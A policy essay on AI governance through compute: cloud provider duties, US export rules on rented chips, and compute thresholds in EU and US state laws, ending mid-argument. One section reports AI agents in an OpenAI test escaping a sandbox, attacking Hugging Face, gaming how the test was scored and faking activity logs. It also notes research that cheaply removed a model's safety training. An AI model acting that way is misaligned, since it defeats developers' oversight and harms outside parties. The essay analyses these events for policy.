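A cloud provider can often tell training from inference by measuring power use and network traffic, without opening a customer's files. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model and exchange corrections after every step, so traffic between the machines is heavy, their power use rises and falls together, and little data leaves the building. A chatbot service receives requests from outside all day, with fewer when its users are asleep. The distinction has become harder to draw because developers now train models partly by having them generate and grade huge numbers of answers, which looks much like inference. A customer could also disguise the pattern by running pointless calculations, if it was willing to pay for the extra computing time.

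The provider normally can't see the customer's data or code. Large customers often rent whole machines, install their own software and encrypt their files. On Nvidia's H100 and later chips, they can also use confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted so that whoever operates the machine can't read it. A provider with physical control of the hardware might get around some of these protections, but customers would leave if it tried. For example, Anthropic trains its models on chips from Google, a direct competitor, and probably wouldn't do so if it thought Google was reading the models.

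A customer's purpose is even harder to determine. Someone who trains a model on protein data may be designing a vaccine or a toxin, and the code could be nearly the same for both. A provider learns more when it runs more of the service itself. If it hosts a finished model, it can scan the questions customers send for signs of abuse. If it rents out bare machines, it may know only how many a customer used and for how long.

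A criminal group that rented several thousand chips to build a tool for attacking hospitals would look to its cloud provider like any other AI start-up, as long as its paperwork was in order. The provider would be at fault if it had not checked who the group was, but rarely for failing to discover what the group was building.

### Four jobs for a cloud provider

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim, Tim Fist, Janet Egan and colleagues ask what governments could reasonably expect of companies in this position. They propose four roles:

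- Securing: protecting customers' models and data, and the data centres themselves, from thieves and saboteurs.
- Keeping records: noting who uses how much computing, so that a government can find out when it has legal grounds to ask.
- Verifying: checking what customers claim, for example that a training run stayed below a legal limit.
- Enforcing: refusing, restricting or cutting off a customer that breaks the rules.

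Security is the least controversial of these, because customers already want it and pay for it. Keeping records adds little expense, since the provider already keeps most of them for billing, and the main question is who may look at them.

Cloud providers can verify quantities well, but most other things badly. A provider can confirm from its records that a customer did no more than 10²⁵ FLOP on its machines, but it cannot tell from a power meter whether the customer tested the finished model for dangerous abilities. Some providers would also have a conflict of interest. Amazon would be verifying Anthropic, in which it has invested billions, and Google would be verifying itself. In such cases, an outside auditor would have to do the verification, or at least check the provider's work.

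The most useful thing a cloud provider can do for a regulator is cut off a customer, but it has to do so before the customer copies the model elsewhere. Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a customer could download them in about 11 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If the provider ends the rental after that, the customer loses one place to run the model but still has a copy of it.

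The provider also needs a reason to act, which often has to come from someone else. It can see that a customer has doubled its order or paid from an unfamiliar bank, but it will usually learn about a cyberattack from the victim or the police.

### Earlier attempts to regulate cloud customers

Egan and Heim had made a narrower proposal in October 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. It borrows from banking, where the law requires banks to identify their clients and report suspicious ones. American cloud providers would do the same for customers whose computing exceeded a threshold, which the government would adjust as the technology changed. Egan and Heim thought this improved on chip controls because a provider can limit how much computing a customer gets and suspend it at any time. It would also have let the United States keep some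 Chinese demand on American clouds, where the government could see it.

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed later that month, adopted part of the idea. It required anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power to the government. The initial threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre. The order did not specify whether to count 16-bit or 8-bit operations, so the threshold could mean about 100,000 H100s or about 50,000. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

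In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and to report any that trained a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The rule would have covered data centres inside the United States, where foreign customers can rent chips that never leave the country. It was still a proposal that December, when The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) noted that the department might update it before the end of the year.

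California came close to imposing the most demanding duties with a bill called SB 1047. Before a customer used enough computing to train one of the largest models, the operator of a cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second would have had to collect the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, and assess whether the customer meant to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because he objected to regulating models by their size and cost. The state's later AI law, SB 53, imposes no such duties on cluster operators.

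The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025 in the last week of the Biden administration, was the broadest attempt. It would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes the exceptions, which mattered more to most buyers than the requirement did. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive chips freely. Elsewhere, a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Large cloud companies from the United States and allied countries could get a single authorisation to build data centres nearly everywhere if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries and put no more than 7% in any one other country.

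The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of the most advanced unpublished models. A provider that trained such a model for a Chinese customer would have needed permission to give the customer its parameters. Chip companies and several foreign governments strongly opposed the rule, partly because it capped chip purchases by friendly countries such as India and Switzerland. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

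No specific American rule on rented computing replaced it for the next year and a half. But BIS told chip sellers in May 2025 to look closely at data centres that drew more than 10 megawatts. In January 2026 it also made new licences for chip sales to China conditional on the buyer screening its remote users and keeping out unauthorised ones (Federal Register, 2026). So a Chinese company with a licensed H200 had more duties about who rented it than an Indonesian company with a better chip, which had hardly any.

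### The rule of November 2026

BIS (2026) announced a new rule on 15 November 2026 and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Agencies seldom credit others for their rules, and WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue this one. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to act on Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

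The rule took effect on 19 November. It regulates the chips that provide computing and does not change the old principle that computing is a service. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies from restricted countries. BIS identifies these companies with its usual headquarters test, which covers Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS will decide applications case by case, and none of the usual licence exceptions apply.

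National Law Review's commentary converts the limit into numbers of chips. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers, exceed the limit. It would take 574 of AMD's MI325X chips, 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s to do the same. INF Tech's 32 racks in Indonesia total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit.

An operator can't stay under the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings, because BIS adds together "linked data centers", sites that share resources and workloads as one system, whether a private cable or the internet connects them. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with many sites may want to separate the machines that serve restricted-country customers from the rest.

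A customer also can't easily avoid being counted by using an intermediary. If a Singaporean company rents the chips and trains a model for a company in Beijing, the computing counts as provided for the Beijing company. Holland & Knight quote a passage from the rule's preamble that also covers customers supplying finished models to a Chinese company. Read literally, this passage could apply to many ordinary software businesses.

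Under BIS's older guidance, a seller that saw no warning signs could rely on what its customer said. Under the new rule, a seller supplying a data centre is expected to obtain information about the centre's own customer checks, including whether people or companies from restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. The seller must be able to give that information to BIS. If the data centre refuses to answer, or can't, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the matter before it ships.

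A data centre in Johor might buy 5,000 H100s for a Malaysian bank and rent 1,000 of them to Alibaba a year later. BIS treats this change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence just as a shipment does. Whoever has the chips at the time must get the licence, even if it had no part in importing them. Exporters now have to warn buyers about this, according to National Law Review.

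Data centres that already provided "significant" computing to restricted-country companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may face limits on future exports. BIS did not define "significant", though WilmerHale think it probably means the 12 million limit.

**An older test with no minimum size.** BIS also says that an existing rule, from October 2023, already covers some rentals. That rule requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" from a restricted country. On BIS's reading, a chip is "for" a Chinese company if that company is the buyer, directly or indirectly, or if it uses more than half of a data centre's computing from a distance. The two tests catch different deals, as these examples with H100s show:

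| Chips in the data centre | Chips rented to one Chinese company | Limit of 12 million TPP | 50% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | Below, at 0.9 million | Licence needed |
| 10,000 | 700 | Below, at 11.1 million | Below, at 7% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Licence needed, at 15.8 million | Below, at 10% |

The rule requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, no matter who rents the chips. To use the exemption for American-owned buyers, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, final destination, product and quantity. The exemption doesn't cover the data-centre test, so Microsoft could receive chips in Malaysia without a licence but would still need one to rent 1,000 H100s to Alibaba. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved buyers. The other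 law firms don't, possibly because the Emirates belong to a group of countries whose older licence requirement the rule restores.

**Recommendation systems.** A data centre may exceed the limit if the extra computing is only for systems that rank or suggest products, services or content, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Chinese-owned shopping and video apps with customers abroad probably benefit most. The exemption is hard to police because a customer could use the same chips to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night, and the provider normally can't see how the chips are used.

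**Data centres in the United States.** The rule applies to exports and to transfers in foreign countries, so it does not cover data centres in the United States. A Chinese company that now needs a licence to rent 5,000 H100s in Malaysia can still rent them in America under this rule. This is an odd gap, since the rule is meant to stop China from training models on American chips. American officials do have more ways to deal with a provider on their own soil, such as subpoenas.

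### What 12 million TPP allows

The limit is on speed, not on total computing, so what a customer can do below it depends on how long it is prepared to wait. At 40% of peak speed:

758 chips × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 33 million seconds ≈ 386 days

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take ten times as long, or more than ten years. Training Llama 3.1, which used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would take about four years. The limit therefore achieves BIS's aim for runs of this size, because no developer would start one if the model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

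It does much less to restrict smaller models. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.79 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. That much work would take 758 chips 153 days. V3 was the basis for R1, the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025. A Chinese company could therefore train a similar model on rented chips in about five months without needing a licence. It could also use the chips to adapt an existing model to a new purpose, which takes far less computing than building one.

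Nobody outside the government seems to know why BIS chose 12 million. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed more than twice as much per buyer each year. The threshold in the Biden order was more than 130 times higher, though it only triggered a reporting requirement. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and I expect many of them to be about the number.

### Whether BIS has the authority

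The rule's weakest point may be its legal basis. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over the movement of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale doubts that this power covers a Malaysian company that rents out computing on chips it already owns. BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if it already had that authority.

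BIS can reasonably defend requiring a licence for new shipments of chips that will serve a Chinese tenant, because export rules have long depended on what the buyer will do with a product. It can also argue that its rules reach changes of use, because they define a transfer within a country as a change in the end use or end user. An agency may also support a bill to remove doubt without conceding that it lacks the power. The 90-day deadline is harder to defend, because a data centre that keeps serving an existing customer has not shipped anything or changed the end use or end user. WilmerHale could not identify which prohibition the required licence would lift.

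Courts may not settle this soon, because the 2018 act exempts export controls from the usual procedure for challenging an agency's rules. They are more likely to consider the question when a company contests a penalty.

Congress could settle it faster through the Remote Access Security Act, introduced by Representative Michael Lawler, which would let BIS control foreigners' use of regulated items through the internet or the cloud. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The Senate has its own version, S. 3519. Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) advises cloud companies to expect more scrutiny of customers with ties to China. The bill could also close the gap for data centres in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A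 Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the bill's aim as bringing some foreign use of American-hosted computing under export controls.

Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott cleared three chip bills for the defence package on 3 December. This bill is not among them, and it will lapse in January if the Senate does not act. The AI Overwatch Act might supply part of the missing authority, because the November draft that Lau and colleagues describe would ban both the sale of the most advanced chips and remote access to them.

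### Deals that were legal at the time

BIS says the 50% test is not new. According to the preamble, the older control "has never been limited" to chips that a restricted company receives itself, and companies that broke it should report themselves. If BIS is right, a supplier that sold chips in 2024 for a Malaysian data centre with one large Chinese tenant may have needed a licence that almost nobody thought necessary. INF Tech's chips in Indonesia could also have needed one, if INF Tech uses more than half of the data centre's computing.

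The words "for an entity" can bear that meaning. But when BIS published them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), an opinion that computing services were outside the EAR was already 14 years old, and BIS then let the business grow openly for three more years. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deals "contestable", but they seem weaker than that. A company hardly deserves blame for breaking a rule that the regulator had given it good reason to think did not exist, and a court may well refuse to uphold a penalty. This reasoning does not protect a company that keeps serving such a customer now.

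### Privacy, and customers with several providers

A data centre has to disclose normally confidential facts about its customers to satisfy a chip seller. Banks make similar disclosures to governments, but a data centre's go first to its supplier, which gives neoclouds the same reason for reluctance as they have with Nvidia's tracking software. An independent auditor could check the records and tell the seller only whether the data centre passes, though it is unclear whether BIS would accept this.

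The limit appears to apply to the combined total for all restricted-country companies at a site, so 80 Chinese start-ups with ten H100s each would exceed it. A provider therefore has to know where even its small customers have their headquarters. It does not have to read their data, and customers lose privacy mostly by answering questions about who owns them and whom they are working for.

A single company can stay under the limit more easily by using several providers. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated data centres. Each rental is below 12 million TPP, and no data centre knows about the others, but the developer has 3,500 chips in total. If it could use them as one machine, it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 84 days instead of 386.

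Combining chips at different sites for one training run is difficult, because the chips exchange data constantly and connections between distant sites are slow. Researchers have developed methods that exchange data less often, but they are somewhat less efficient. Connecting the sites might also make them "linked data centers", but the customer would have made the link, and the providers might never notice. The developer wouldn't need to connect the sites to run finished models or try out many small experiments.

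Only someone who could compare all five customer lists would see the total. BIS is the obvious candidate to do this, but the rule only requires sellers to have the information ready, so BIS would have to ask for it and then match company names across five countries.

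## Model developers and the limits of compute as a measure

Even a complete set of customer lists would show only how much computing power a developer had bought. The developer chooses the training data, decides which abilities to encourage, and can test the model before anyone else has it. It also decides whether to publish the parameters, sell access or keep the model for its own use. This control is the main reason most AI laws place their heaviest duties on developers.

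Those laws still need a way to identify the developers they apply to. A developer has to budget for compute in advance, so it can tell before training whether it will exceed a compute threshold. Dangerous abilities are harder to use as a test because nobody knows a model's abilities until after training, and experts disagree about how to measure them. A compute threshold therefore works as a filter for models that somebody ought to examine, but it doesn't establish whether they are dangerous.

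### Which developers the laws cover

The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and has two thresholds. A model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text, according to the guidelines summarised in Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025). A model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy.

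The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also test the model for dangers, reduce the ones it finds, report serious incidents and protect the parameters from theft. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines explain how to estimate training compute from either the hardware or the model's architecture (European Commission, 2025).

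California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a developer that meets only this compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report, and every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and, according to the law firm O'Melveny, regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Penalties reach $1 million per violation.

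New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers based on their spending on compute rather than their revenue, but later amendments brought it close to California's law. Illinois' SB 315 is similar. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three laws define a reportable incident identically.

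| Law | Compute | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | None | Documentation, data summary, copyright policy |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Risk testing, security, incident reports |
| California SB 53, all frontier developers | 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Transparency report, incident reports |
| California SB 53, large developers | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million | Safety framework, reports on internal use |
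| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |

The tenfold difference between Europe's and California's compute thresholds affects well-known models. Llama 3.1, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above Europe's threshold for systemic risk but below California's. DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it is below both.

The revenue test spares small firms the cost of compliance, but it also favours well-funded firms that have no sales. Investors valued the laboratory Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in 2025, before it had a product. If such a company trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, it would face only the lighter duties under California law.

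### When someone else changes the model

Most companies that work with large models train an existing one further, which is called fine-tuning. Under the EU guidelines, a company that does this becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission assumes such a change when the extra training takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the test applies only to downstream companies, because further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

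Suppose a company in Lyon fine-tunes Llama 3.1 on 1,000 H100s for 30 days, at 40% of peak speed:

compute used ≈ 1,000 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

threshold ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The company has used about 8% of the compute that would make it a provider, and would have to run the chips for about a year to reach that amount. If Meta had not published the model's size and training data, and the company could not estimate the original compute, Freshfields says it should use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The company would reach the systemic-risk threshold in about 97 days.

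When a modifier crosses the compute threshold, its documentation, data summary and copyright policy usually need to cover only the data and compute it added, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. But if the model carries systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", so the high threshold is deliberate.

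A modification can change a model a great deal while using very little compute. For *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling*, published in January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 worked solutions. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP. The original training had taken about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the researchers used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute that would have made them providers. The original model solved 8 of 30 hard competition math problems, and the fine-tuned version solved 15.

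Removing safeguards is also cheap. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A company that modified a dangerous model to comply with criminals' requests would therefore almost never become the model's provider under the one-third test.

SB 53 adds the compute used for later fine-tuning to that of the original training run. This works well when one developer does both, but it is less clear whether a small company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's 10²⁶ FLOP model becomes a frontier developer.

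Responsibility could instead depend on fault rather than compute. Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* describes bills in Rhode Island and New York that cover AI conduct for which a human would be liable. The original developer would be liable, however careful it had been, if neither the user nor a company that modified the model intended the conduct or was negligent. This approach would make a company that strips out safeguards liable, provided that a victim can identify it and prove what it did.

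### How ability outgrows training compute

Export controls on chips also rely on a link between compute and ability, but at least four things weaken that link. If a model's abilities depended only on its training compute, limiting chips would limit abilities in proportion.

Better designs, cleaner data and improved training methods let a developer reach a given result with less compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, which makes training roughly three times as efficient each year. Aaron Scher compared models by their scores on tests of ability and got the much higher figure in the title of his December 2025 analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

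The two estimates measure different things. Test scores include gains from fine-tuning and from copying other models, which a measure of text prediction mostly misses. Scher's figure also describes how quickly others can match an existing level of performance, and developers may train specifically for popular tests. Scher's figure is therefore probably too high as a guide to general ability, while the other estimate, three times a year, may be too low for a company that is catching up. Five months after Meta released Llama 3.1, DeepSeek reported that V3 matched or beat it on most tests with about a tenth of the compute, though Meta had chosen a conservative design.

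The choice of estimate matters a great deal for policy:

time for the required compute to fall tenfold = log 10 ÷ log (yearly efficiency gain)

If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year, a tenfold reduction takes about 25 months. If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, the same reduction takes less than seven months. Under the American limit on rented computing, a Chinese company with 758 H100s needs 386 days for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. After a year of progress, it could get the same result in 129 days at the slower rate, or in less than a week at the faster one.

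A model can often solve a harder problem if it uses more computing while answering, either by writing out more intermediate steps or by trying several solutions and picking the best. When their model was about to stop reasoning, Muennighoff and colleagues added the word "Wait" to its text, which made it continue and sometimes correct itself. It then solved 17 of the 30 problems instead of 15, with no further training.

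The gain was small, but thresholds that count only training compute would miss even a large one. Chip controls work better here, because generating long answers also requires chips. Long answers make inference hardware, including chips like the H20, more important to those controls.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The teacher's developer has already paid for the compute that produced good answers. In the s1 experiment, for example, the 1,000 worked solutions came from one of Google's Gemini models.

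Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports stricter chip controls, so its account warrants some caution. The account also doesn't show how much the exchanges improved the companies' models.

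Distillation still requires a teacher model, and whoever runs that model can limit suspicious accounts. New York's legislators tried to cover distillation in their June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The s1 experiment would have fallen far below that threshold.

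**Published weights.** When a developer publishes a model's parameters, also called its weights, others can use the model without repeating the training. They need only enough hardware to run or fine-tune it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models with published weights trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In August 2025, it found that a single high-end consumer graphics card could run models as good as the frontier models from a year or less earlier.

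These comparisons also rely on standard tests, so the gap in practical work may be larger. But no threshold or chip control can recall the files. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that "the genie is out of the bottle".

### Why the frontier still needs the most chips

Defenders of compute controls accept most of this but reply that efficiency gains also help large developers. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish an access effect, in which more developers can reach a given level of ability, from a performance effect, in which those with the most compute use the same improvements to reach a higher one.

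Suppose one developer can use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and another can use 10²⁴, and a new method makes training ten times as efficient. The smaller developer can now build a model that used to take 10²⁵ FLOP, and the larger one can build a model that would have taken 10²⁷, so the larger developer is still a hundred times ahead.

Large developers may even gain more from better methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested well-known improvements on small models. Those improvements and others from the literature explained less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency, while earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the difference came from methods whose benefits appear only at large scale. Developers also need chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods. A company that distils or downloads someone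 else's model can't easily surpass that model by doing so.

This is a good reason to expect that the most capable general models will keep coming from the developers with the most compute. Sastry and colleagues make the same link, though they note that specialised systems can achieve impressive results with much less. The argument is weaker where danger depends on an absolute level of ability. A model that can break into a hospital's computers can still do so after better models appear, unless the hospital improves its defences. Controls on compute can give the hospital time to do that, perhaps two years or perhaps a few months, depending on which efficiency estimate is more accurate.

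A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. As chips get cheaper, more companies cross it with models that are no longer exceptional, while efficient developers build more capable models below it. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the unexceptional models but also miss more of the capable ones. The California State Assembly's analysis notes that the state's technology department may advise legislators on changing whom SB 53 covers, and the Commission can amend the European threshold. Legislators and the Commission would do better to add tests of models' abilities than to keep adjusting the threshold.

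### The control on exporting model weights

In January 2025 BIS tried to control finished models directly. Its AI Diffusion Rule, better known for its limits on chips, contained what Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* calls the first export controls on model weights. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, from the law firm Wiley, explains that these controls covered unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporters needed a licence for every destination unless an exception applied, and a broad exception covered companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries.

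The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended the control to models that foreign developers trained abroad on chips made with American technology, according to King & Spalding. A developer in the Gulf could therefore have needed American permission to send its own model to another country. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* treated it as a red flag if a cloud provider helped train such a model for companies from certain countries, so the provider would have had to ask what its customer was building.

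Published models were exempt from the licence requirement. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* reports that closed models less powerful than the best published one were also exempt, even above the compute threshold. These exemptions were sensible, since requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download achieves nothing. But any developer in the world could reduce the number of closed models that needed a licence by publishing a more powerful model.

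The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and Holland & Knight confirm that BIS formally removed the weights control on 19 November 2026. BIS did not write another licence requirement for the weights themselves.

Even an enforced control would have depended on nobody making an unauthorised copy. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Meta could still refuse applicants, but they could get the model anyway. A smuggler needs more chips to supply more customers, whereas one copy of a model can be duplicated for any number of them. For weights, then, the developer's duty to prevent theft is the most valuable one.

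### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested how these duties work when a developer loses control of an unreleased model. OpenAI was measuring how well its models, acting as agents, could exploit software flaws. According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts published models and datasets.

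Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to get the answers, as early accounts had said. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it, and OpenAI (2026) identified its own models five days later.

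OpenAI arguably had no duty under the state laws to report any of this. The laws define four kinds of reportable incident, three of which require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth requires that a model use deceptive techniques against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A California emergency-services official told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

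The argument for reporting has since become somewhat stronger. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception. It is still hard to show from an attack with limited damage that there is a greater risk of catastrophe, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena object that such a test requires evidence of the risk before a report is due, although officials often need the report to judge the risk. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

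The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a systemic-risk model. This provision fits the attack much better, though it is less certain whether it applies to the unreleased model.

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable for the employee's conduct. Weil explains that this rule does not cover AI agents, because the law does not treat them as employees or as persons with duties, so Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were negligent. Weil thinks this would be difficult, because OpenAI had taken precautions and had a legitimate reason to test models with fewer safeguards. He therefore favours strict liability, under which a company pays for harm from an unusually dangerous activity even if it was careful, as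 the keeper of a tiger does.

Weil was writing before OpenAI published its technical report in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A developer that ignores such signs is much easier to call negligent than one surprised by a new flaw. The outside investigators did not settle the matter, because they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

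California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine about conduct that endangers the community, rather than on SB 53's reporting rules. Bonta says OpenAI misled the public about its precautions, and he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims.

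The complaint states that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* gives the penalty as $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 of them would cost the two named defendants a total of $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but the orders to change OpenAI's practices probably matter more than the penalties.

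Both defendants named in the suit are OpenAI entities. The suit also lists 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later, but so far it names no chip designer or cloud provider. When 15 states demanded answers about the attack, they too addressed OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

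This seems right on the known facts. The agents could not have run without chips, so the suppliers helped cause the attack. But OpenAI would have passed any customer check, and the export rules on sales to China did not apply to an American company's internal test. A cloud provider monitoring power use would have seen the usual activity of agents at work. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required cluster operators to be able to shut down a customer's machines. The attack lasted about two and a half days, so a shutdown could have cut it short, but only if someone had traced it to OpenAI in time.

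A provider that also carries the customer's internet traffic might notice an attack leaving its network. It is reasonable to expect that provider to watch for attacks, warn the customer and disconnect machines that keep attacking others. Suppliers can also ask more of their customers now that OpenAI's failures are public. Microsoft, which rents computing to OpenAI and owns a large stake in it, could require an outside review of the sandbox before providing capacity for future dangerous tests.

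## Why enforcement gets harder further down the chain

Many supporters of chip controls have come to believe that rules are harder to enforce closer to the finished model. They base this on comparisons such as the fact that ASML knows where it installed every EUV machine it has sold, while Meta cannot tell how many people have copies of Llama 3.1. More precisely, the claim is that a given enforcement effort prevents the largest share of violations for chipmaking tools and a smaller share at each later stage: factories, chips, rented computing and models.

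To prevent a violation, someone has to notice it in time and then be able to stop it:

share of violations prevented = chance of noticing an attempt × chance of stopping it once noticed

Five premises support the claim:

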